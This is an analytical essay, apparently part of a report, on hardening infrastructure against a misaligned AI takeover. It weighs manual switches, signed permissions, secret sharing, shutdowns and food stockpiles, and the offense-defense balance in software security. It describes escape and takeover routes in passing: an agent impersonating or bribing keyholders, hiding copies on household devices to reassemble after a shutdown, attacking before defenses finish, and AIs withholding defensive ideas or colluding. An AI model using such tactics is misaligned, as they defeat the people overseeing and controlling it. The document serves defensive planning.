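In the 1940s Soviet agencies reused some of their one-time pads, so American codebreakers were able to read part of the traffic. If two messages use the same pad, subtracting one coded message from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two original messages. A codebreaker who correctly guesses one message can then work out the other.

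A one-time pad is the one unbreakable code, but it doesn't stop someone from changing a message. If AIvan adds 1 to the first digit of 3247, Bob receives 4247 and decodes it as 8305 instead of 7305. An order to shut down a power station therefore needs separate proof of who sent it.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum critique of the RAND report, argues that attackers with only human intelligence have already beaten the safeguards RAND finds promising. For example, the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though the computers it targeted were air-gapped, meaning they had no connection to outside networks. Encryption fails if someone tricks the person who holds the key.

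In these examples, people and procedures failed, but the physical and mathematical limits did not. The failures are a good reason to engineer everything around those limits more carefully. They also weaken the RAND report's suggestion, quoted in the critique, that many existing safeguards "might be sufficient" to keep out an arbitrarily intelligent agent, because safeguards as they exist today include faults like these.

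| Safeguard | What cleverness alone won't do | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permission checked by hardware | Forge the signature | Somebody steals the signing key, or the chip has a flaw |
| Manual switch | Reconnect equipment that a person has unplugged | Software can override the switch, or nobody can reach it |
| Offline backup | Erase a copy that has no connection | The copy already contains the intruder, or nobody has tested restoring it |
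| Dependence on power, chips and networks | Run without them | The agent has spread to machines that nobody has identified |

A company that keeps backups for 30 days may have no clean copy left if it discovers an intruder after 60 days.

The newest of these ideas is to build a permission check into a robot's hardware, where software couldn't override it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who wrote *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permission from infrastructure that people control. If permissions lasted a week and renewals were spread evenly across the week, half of a hijacked fleet would stop within three and a half days after people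 stopped issuing them, and the rest within seven days.

But the same design gives an attacker a new target. An agent that blocked the signal for a week could stop every delivery vehicle and hospital robot without hijacking any of them. Permissions that last longer reduce that danger, but they also let hijacked robots run longer.

### The people who hold the keys

An agent that can't forge a signature can still persuade, deceive or bribe an insider into signing. As defenders close the technical routes, these methods make up a larger share of the remaining routes. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this, but they argue that persuasion is never assured and that each attempt risks exposure. They recommend requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret among them.

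Defenders can also split a secret mathematically. If the secret is 5, a dealer can draw the line y = 5 + 3x and give three people one point each: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 5. One person alone can't work out the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no hint about the size of the secret. With this scheme, an agent has to win over two people, while the defenders can lose one person and still recover the secret.

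How much this helps depends on whether the keyholders make independent mistakes. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of persuading a given keyholder, and half of failed attempts expose the agent. By the formula from section 2, an agent that needs one keyholder succeeds before being caught about 18% of the time. An agent that needs three who judge independently succeeds about 0.2% of the time. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of fooling all three with a single false story, such as a faked emergency call from their director, the agent succeeds about 10% of the time. The keyholders therefore need separate ways of checking a request, and adding a fourth who relies on the same phone call would hardly help.

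The critique of the RAND report considers chains of several people the report's strongest idea. It also describes an old experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, though some gatekeepers held out. Because both participants were human, the results show that a lone gatekeeper is a poor safeguard but reveal little about what an AI would achieve.

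Hackenburg and colleagues tested real systems in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford. AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more relevant to security because people acted on what they heard by giving money.

A threefold advantage in fundraising doesn't imply a threefold advantage in persuading an engineer to hand over a key. Giving to charity is legal and usually admirable, while an employee who hands over a key may lose his job or go to prison. He may also have training, a rulebook and a colleague to ask. But an agent can use methods that the fundraising figure doesn't cover, including bribes, threats and impersonation. It could impersonate the engineer's manager, for example, and get the key without persuading him to break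 a rule.

An agent also needs to persuade only the most receptive employee, not the average one. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help it, and 5% of the others would report the approach. An agent that contacts employees one after another has about a 2% chance of finding a helper before somebody reports it. If nobody does, the agent will almost certainly find a helper in a large enough workforce. Making reporting easy, and not punishing people who were nearly fooled, could matter more than making each employee harder to persuade.

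### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's scheme covers what happens after these defenses fail. It divides cases of loss of control into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. Response plans are useful only in the costly cases, so the impossible ones have to be prevented.

He then divides the costly cases by cause. In accidental loss of control, systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, for example when many AI systems compete for electricity and exhaust it before anyone can intervene. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

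Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range, parts of the electric grid disconnect when its frequency drifts too far, and stock exchanges halt trading. In an accident, cutting the connection ends the dangerous interaction, so operators can investigate and reset quickly. An adversary can wait for the reset, so he recommends a deliberate series of steps in adversarial cases. Harsher steps would need authorization from higher officials, and each step would stay in force until somebody had verified that the threat was gone.

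| Severity | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious restriction on infrastructure | Kill switches, closed test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| Class 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, splitting national networks | Cutting networks, denying the agent computing power |
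| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across borders | Shutting down power and production |

The flash crash of 2010 fits the reasoning about accidents, but the scheme is harder to apply when responders don't know which kind they face. The attack on Hugging Face had features of both kinds, since it was a byproduct of a test but the agents coordinated it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't worked out how responders should tell the two apart.

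One partial answer is to separate the shutdown from the restart. Responders can cut a connection automatically whether they face an accident or an adversary, since delay is harmful in both cases. If they then mistake an adversary for an accident and reset, the adversary can act again, while mistaking an accident for an adversary prolongs the outage. Where an outage is bearable, it is safer to require a human decision before restarting. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar "safe mode", in which systems would run after a breaker trips until people have verified that the threat is over.

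Automatic shutdown is much less attractive when the shutdown itself is a disaster. If a national breaker tripped by mistake once every ten years and a real emergency happened once every fifty, there would be five false shutdowns for every necessary one. That may be tolerable for a single data center but not for a country's electricity, which is why Gruetzemacher generally leaves decisions about Class 2 measures to people. He makes an exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, in case people have lost the ability to act.

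Someone also has to choose the thresholds. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, and no common framework among governments for responding to it. Exercises may help officials learn what they would need to know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played an American national security committee and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

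### From impossible to extremely costly

Gruetzemacher's most hopeful claim is that preparation can make regaining control from an agent extremely costly instead of impossible. If an agent controls a country's power stations and only software can shut them down, the operators may have no way to regain control. If each station has a manual switch that no software can bypass, and restarting needs two people physically present, the operators can regain control by causing a blackout. The agent is as capable as before, but it can no longer control the stations permanently.

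This example works because it concerns a single route. To show that a whole class of disasters has become reversible, planners would need to know every other route, and a single one they missed might still make recovery impossible. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, but admits that this would take significant resources, would probably never end, and has no obvious organization to manage it. His examples also assume that systems considered secure today would resist a superintelligence, which his critics dispute.

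He considers this work politically easier than slowing AI development or solving alignment. That seems right for switches and backups, which are useful in ordinary emergencies, but less convincing for the rest of his program. He concedes that regulating biological equipment and other technologies with both civilian and military uses would be more contentious.

*Hardening against AI takeover* raises two further problems, speed and scale. RAND admits that security assessments need frequent repetition, which might take years, and a fast-moving AI would not allow that much time. Weapons, water supplies, food, nuclear plants and self-driving cars would all need protection. The paper still supports doing the work, because safeguards at the point of harm would work against AI from any developer, including an open-weight model whose owner had removed its safety training.

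Gruetzemacher also insists that any new infrastructure law account for adversarial AI as well as human attackers. A manual switch designed for storms might pass every storm drill but still be vulnerable to an attacker because it sits in an unlocked cabinet and has a remote override for convenience.

### Turning off the internet

The most drastic option is a simultaneous worldwide shutdown of the infrastructure an agent uses. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do on its own, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He left out local measures such as cutting power to one data center, so his results are little evidence about how to stop an agent caught early.

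One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts it to about a tenth of its strength. Data centers might therefore survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back.

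Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but nobody designed it to have an off switch. The most practical target Vermeer found is the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep local copies of these addresses, which would keep working for about a day, and an agent could use the numerical addresses directly far more easily than people could.

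Physical disconnection is harder to get around but also harder to carry out. More than 1,000 exchange points link the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would continue through private links and satellites, and an agent might need only a little.

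He also considered specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These seemed more promising to him, but still highly speculative. He concluded that existing options are unlikely to work reliably, so preventing a crisis is the top priority, and that countries should coordinate before one happens.

Vermeer judges the nuclear option by whether it would reduce the agent's ability to do harm more than people's ability to respond, and the other shutdown options can be judged the same way. Cutting power to a computer cluster that the agent needs can easily pass this test. A global shutdown could fail it badly, because the people removing the agent would have to coordinate without the internet while everyone else tried to find food.

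### Outlasting the shutdown

A shutdown contains an agent, but people still have to remove it. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that has hidden pieces of itself on many household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles it once the emergency ends. The agent would then have learned from its failed attempt. If people restore everything too early, they face the original danger again after going through the shutdown.

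Society has to be able to endure a shutdown for longer than it takes to find and remove the agent. Suppose removal takes two weeks, shops have food for five days and hospital generators have fuel for three. Hospitals would force a partial restart on the fourth day, and hunger would force a wider one soon after, with the agent still in place. Leaders who foresaw this would probably refuse to order the shutdown, and an agent could foresee it too. Stocks of food and fuel therefore help make a shutdown a workable option, as well as reducing the suffering it causes.

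Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to begin because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Grain is fairly cheap. About 0.6 kilograms meets a person's daily energy needs, so a country of 50 million people would need some 900,000 tonnes for a month. At $300 a tonne, that would cost $270 million before storage. Distribution is harder because stores and trucking companies rely on computers to know what to send where. A workable plan therefore needs paper records, local depots and some way to pay when card networks are down. People also need clean water and fuel to cook the grain.

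Restoring electricity takes longer than switching it off. Most large power stations need outside power to start, so grid operators keep a few that can start without it and use them to start the others. The two people who must approve a restart need instructions and keys they can use without a network. In cold countries, a loss of natural gas in midwinter could be as dangerous as a loss of power.

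Medicines spoil and expire, so a government can't stockpile them once and leave them in a warehouse. Hospitals can hold a larger reserve and use the oldest stock first, which takes more storage space but wastes little. The reserve should favor drugs such as insulin, which some patients can't go without for even a few days.

Most of these preparations also help in floods, wars and ordinary cyberattacks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments an economic reason to pay for resilience. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, so a country's gain from AI is what remains after paying for the damage. A country that recovers well could overtake one that adopted advanced AI first.

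Operators could also recover in stages, reconnecting one region at a time, starting its computers in a restricted mode and watching for signs of the agent before reconnecting the next. If they doubted the agent was gone, they could replace the computers and network equipment, which Gruetzemacher says would give nearly complete confidence that it had been removed. He doubts that anyone would pay for this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival. He also judges recovery by whether people remain free to change course, since emergency powers that never ended could do lasting harm.

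### Would doubt deter an agent?

Gruetzemacher claims that good preparation could discourage an agent from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of success. This makes sense for an agent that has something to lose. Suppose an agent values success at 100, its present position at 30 and a failed attempt at 0. It expects to gain by trying only if it thinks its chance of success is above 30%, so defenses that lower its estimate from 50% to 20% would deter it.

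An agent that expects its developers to replace it next month has much less to lose. If it values its remaining time at 1, a 20% chance of success is worth taking, and defenders would have to reduce that chance below 1% to deter it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system about to be replaced might take significant risks. This exception is a problem because developers replace their models often and are especially likely to replace one they distrust.

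Deterrence also depends on the agent's estimate of its chances. An agent that believes it has a 40% chance of success will try even if the true figure is 20%, and current agents often misjudge what they can do. The attempt would then probably fail, but people would still have to deal with the consequences.

An agent that expects to become more capable may wait to attack, and people could mistake the delay for successful deterrence. If it expects the defenses to improve, it has a reason to hurry. An agent with a 40% chance of success today and a 10% chance next year would do better to act now, so the risk of attack could be highest shortly before a long, public hardening program is finished. Defenders can reduce this risk by installing the switches and stocking the food before they deploy the systems they are worried about.

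## Defenders who use AI themselves

In most of the examples so far, the attacker uses AI and the defender relies on people, rules and equipment. Defenders can use AI too, and some researchers expect it to help them more than it helps attackers. Security scholars call this comparison the offense-defense balance. The best evidence comes from software, where both sides were using AI on a large scale by 2026.

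### What defenders start with

A company looking for flaws in its own software has the source code, the design documents and a private copy that it can attack as often as it likes. An outsider attacking the company's website usually sees only what the server sends back, and each probe may set off an alarm. The company can also find and repair flaws before it releases a program, so attackers never get to use them. An AI model that can read a million lines of code is most useful to someone who has the code. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can read.

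Defenders can also get new models first, because the developer decides who may use a model before its release. They have adopted superhuman tools before, and Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to another program. To test software that opens pictures, a fuzzer repeatedly changes a few bytes of a normal picture at random and has the software open the result, far faster than any person could. If an altered file makes the software run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further. A crash often reveals a flaw that an attacker could use. Google has run fuzzers on important open-source programs for free since 2016, and by 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

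Attackers could run the same fuzzers, but developers ran them on each new version, so attackers mostly found only the flaws that developers had missed. Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent for AI, though, because they find crashes but don't turn them into working attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites research in which that second step took an expert about three weeks on average. The models that took over AISI's simulated networks can do both steps. Fuzzers also have no goals of their own, so nobody had to consider whether one was hiding a flaw it had found.

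### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, conclude that when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together, the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They reach this conclusion for both software flaws and ground invasions.

In their model of software flaws, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. Each flaw the attacker finds has a D/N chance of having been found and closed by the defender, so the attacker can expect A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

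When the attacker and defender both put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything he finds. With a lot of effort on both sides, the defender finds almost every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, where doubling the length can far more than double its usefulness, because an attacker can walk around half a wall but not a whole one.

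They list four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

1. A defender who does everything possible at one point of attack can stop the attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can do this at every point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can probably find a gap.
4. An attack that fails at every point fails altogether, and one gap is enough for some success.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each has an 80% chance of hitting, an average of 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 200 out of 1,000. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors keeps helping the attacker, because no defender can launch enough interceptors to block every path.

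The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides instead use similar AI models and so find similar flaws, defenders benefit, because they have already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. But companies also keep writing new code, and AI lets them write it faster, which adds flaws and helps attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think the short-term effect of automated searching is unclear, and expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

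Another assumption in the model is that the defender closes each flaw as soon as it finds it. The result changes a good deal if the defender repairs only some of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs half | If it repairs one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
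| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first. More searching later favors defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. If they repair half, it keeps helping the attacker.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

The first large test of automated repair went well. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software. According to DARPA, the seven finalists together found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and wrote fixes for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted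 flaws and repaired 25%.

The finalists repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found. But this figure pools all the teams, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The contest also went no further than submitting a fix that passed the tests, so no team had to convince a busy programmer that the flaw was real.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, and in June announced that it would add around 150 more organizations, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*. Anthropic also searched open-source software and reported what it found to the maintainers, the people who look after each program, often as volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count.

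| Stage | Number by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of what Anthropic reported, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) on May 22, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). But between the two counts, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about 3 fixes a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if the reports stopped.

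Outsiders have been harsher. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). His November count, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), was only 217, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings in between. It isn't clear why the ledger lists far fewer fixes than Anthropic's own total of 629. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

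Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he could trace to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but attackers never use most flaws, and a program meant to find flaws before attackers do should produce a low number if it works. He also reports that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which may be better news than he suggests. If many of these are flaws that other people found independently, different searchers are finding the same flaws, and that correlation favors defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Some of the duplicates may instead be Anthropic's models reporting one flaw twice.

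The quality of the reports is also disputed. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, found many false reports. He received 45, and of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Curl is only one project, and its code has been examined more thoroughly than most. Still, each false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real one. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

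Organizations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Techzine reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. Firefox has paid developers and updates itself on most users' computers. Companies using Anthropic's scanning product on their own code fixed 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, HotHardware reports. So the delay is mostly in handing flaws over to outsiders to fix, and money can probably shorten it. In August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI said in September that it planned to use its own program, Daybreak, to widen access to its models and loosen their restrictions on cyber work.

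### Getting the fix installed

After a maintainer releases a fix, every organization that uses the program still has to install it. A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner while patients are waiting, and may need the manufacturer's approval to change the scanner's software. A water utility may run pumps on a system whose supplier no longer exists. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew that patching is really difficult for operators of critical infrastructure, and that nobody knows how much the new tools will help organizations with few resources.

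Garfinkel and Dafoe's result concerns defenders who invest more when attackers do, and many organizations don't. Murphy and Stone call such organizations "trailing-edge" and argue that the usual debate about offense and defense leaves them out. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor login. Trailing-edge companies usually spend more only after an attack. Murphy and Stone think this was often a reasonable bet while skilled criminals were scarce. They add that customers bear much of the damage from a breach, so a company has less reason to prevent it than society does.

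When other defenders use AI to find flaws faster, a slow organization can even end up worse off for a while. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install each fix and its suppliers release five serious fixes a month. At any time, there are about 10 publicly known flaws that the hospital hasn't fixed. If AI raises the number of fixes to 50 a month, there are about 100, and the hospital would have to install each fix within six days to get back to 10. Because the flaws were already in its systems, fixing them gives the hospital some protection against attackers who could have found them unaided, but in the meantime it is more exposed to the many attackers who can only follow a published description.

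AI could also help with installation, for instance by testing whether a patch breaks anything, and with detection, where the problem in section 4 was a thousand false alarms a day. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, suggests that defenders could set more sensitive alert thresholds if AI made false alarms easier to handle. A rule that produced 10,000 false alarms a day would be useless to human analysts but might be practical for a model. Lohn also suggests that AI could help attackers by making each attempt in a mass attack different. When a worm or other mass attack tries the same target many times, the attempts usually all succeed or all fail, because every copy does the same thing.

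### What a head start is worth

The value of giving defenders a model first depends on how soon attackers have something similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average in general ability. AISI's 2026 estimate for cyber tasks was four to seven months, although Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview's first complete attack after only about three months.

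Six and a half weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. After nearly seven months, at the long end of AISI's range, they had fixed 629, and about seven of every eight reports still had not led to a fix. A head start is still useful, especially to a company like Mozilla that can use it immediately, but few other maintainers moved that fast.

A lead in AI may help defenders less in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model. It also argues that a lead disappears as performance in a field nears its ceiling, where the best model can hardly do better than one a year older.

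Misaligned agents may instead run on a new model before defenders get it, since a company's own agents get its newest model first. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August, defenders received the model's findings but not the model itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). That policy makes sense against human misuse, but if an agent built on the model were misaligned, outside defenders would face it without ever having been able to study the model directly.

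### Buterin's case for defense

The most detailed argument that defenders could hold out against a superintelligence is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the bad ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario's world has cured cancer by 2029.

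On biological attack, he estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others, so a factor of 18 would bring that number to about 0.8 and end the outbreak, but a factor of 10 would leave it at 1.5. His figures also assume that nearly everybody has the equipment. In the example in section 5, cleaner air in every school and workplace cut transmission by a factor of only about 2, because people also infect each other at home. But he argues that the defenses don't need to stop every infection, because a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to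 lose.

He thinks defenders will have a strong advantage over hackers in the long run. If only attackers had a bug finder, they would find many bugs, but if everyone has one, developers will run it before release and leave attackers nothing to find. He expects bugs to persist in unimportant software and where human intentions are hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence for the trend is weak, just a chart of bug rates from an AI-written survey. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario supposes.

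To defend against persuasion, he wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A manipulator would then face both the person and an AI only slightly less capable than itself. If universal use is too ambitious, equipping politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough.

He says all this holds only if Consensus-1 does not control every police force and army, cannot hack every country's defenses at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He also accepts that defense is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, so he favors spreading the technology and worries about plans in which one well-meaning company wins the race.

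Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting requires surveillance of everyone, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system. Another reason for this preference is that defensive AI has to obey the law and a hostile AI doesn't, as otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. A security company may block an intruder on its client's network, but it generally may not break into a foreign server to stop them. This limit hardly affects defenders who are protecting their own systems. Defenders also have lawful advantages, such as money, staff and help from the authorities.

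Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces Buterin's essay with comments. He agrees that armor is better where it is feasible, but says it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armor. In most cases, feasibility seems to depend on the cost per target. Armor is cheap for Firefox because one repair protects all its users, but no country could afford to protect every building from every weapon.

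### The objections, and Davidson's answers

Kokotajlo mainly objects that there may be no friendly AI close behind the leader. He expects the leading companies to absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, so the AIs that develop the wearable vaccine printers would be the same misaligned ones, or their derivatives. He fears that an honest rival six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. He also points out that securing a country's power grid against hacking doesn't protect it from an army of robots.

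Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the AIs building the defenses would also be the attackers. In the scenario, the best AIs are all allied, so if one defensive technology would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that chatbots have drawn some users into delusions, and asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk them out of it. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in defenses.

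Glasswing partly answers Yudkowsky, because Anthropic held back a dangerous model and gave defenders access to it first. But the company had strong commercial reasons to do so, and the repairs came slowly, as he would have predicted.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, offered two replies. One is that a six-month lag matters less than Kokotajlo thinks, because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would take years. If a misaligned AI needed three years to build factories and robots, rivals six months behind would have comparable technology for most of that time. This reply works well for a slow takeover that depends on factories, but it doesn't address one that begins with a two-week hacking campaign. Defenders would also need years to install filters and sensors.

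His other reply concerns withheld ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. If the AI hid five ideas and the experts had a 30% chance of thinking of each, they would think of at least one about 83% of the time. But an honest AI would also miss some of the experts' ideas, so one gap in its list means little. The experts would have to notice that the missing ideas were the ones that threatened a disloyal AI. They also couldn't list ideas that no human would think of, or easily tell whether a poor design was deliberate.

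Kokotajlo compared the position of the company's staff to that of the public toward OpenAI today. Many people would like OpenAI to adopt safeguards against its own power, but it can fund other worthy projects instead, and outsiders never agree that this proves bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison was too pessimistic. He argued that a company's staff control their AI much more than a few nonprofits control OpenAI, so it would make a difference if all the staff insisted on defensive work. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation, but he had imagined leaders who trusted their AI.

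Finnveden also raised the problem that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity and share the proceeds. Davidson asked why none of them would make a deal with people instead, since a single defector could expose the rest and people can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden favors offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough or could always judge which AI was telling the truth. There is hardly any evidence on this part of the dispute.

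### When the gap is too wide

The difference in ability that a six-month lag represents depends on the pace of progress. If ability doubles every seven months, the rate Buterin gave for the length of tasks that AI can complete, a system six months behind has about 55% of the leader's ability. At the four-month doubling time that AISI estimated in 2026, it has about 35%. If AI systems were improving themselves so fast that ability doubled every month, it would have less than 2%. Doubling the length of tasks isn't the same as doubling the power to attack, but the arithmetic explains how Davidson and Kokotajlo can disagree about the same six-month lag.

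Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could have an advantage over defenders without being more intelligent. The computers that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, so equally capable defenders would be vastly outnumbered in skilled labor. In *Racing through a minefield*, published later that year, he urged cautious developers to deploy safe systems quickly to protect the world from other people's AI, which suggests he thought a lead could also help defenders.

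Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a wide enough gap in intelligence defeats preparation, because defenders can't prepare for methods they can't imagine. They compare humanity to Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive, who had no reason to expect weapons that killed at a distance with a noise. The comparison is a fair illustration of surprise, but it applies less to defenses that don't depend on guessing the method, such as a switch that cuts a machine's power, and it doesn't show how wide the gap has to be. The conquest is also poor evidence of what superior technology could have done alone, because the Spanish had many thousands of local allies and brought smallpox.

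### What the dispute turns on

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree more than their tone suggests. Buterin concedes that defense fails against a developer who is far ahead, and Kokotajlo concedes that an aligned rival, if one existed, could foil any particular method of attack by preparing carefully. Which of them is right depends mainly on whether the world meets four conditions, some of which are easier to check than others.

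| Condition for defense to work | What researchers can measure now | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The best defender is not far behind the attacker | The lag between models on the same tests | Whether the lag would grow if AI sped up AI research |
| There is time to deploy | Days to release and install a fix, and how many buildings or machines have a protection | How long an agent would wait before attacking |
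| Defending and attacking systems are independent | Shared suppliers, and whether two models miss the same flaws | Whether they would cooperate |
| At least one capable defender is trustworthy | How a model behaves in tests | What it would do if it were confident of success |

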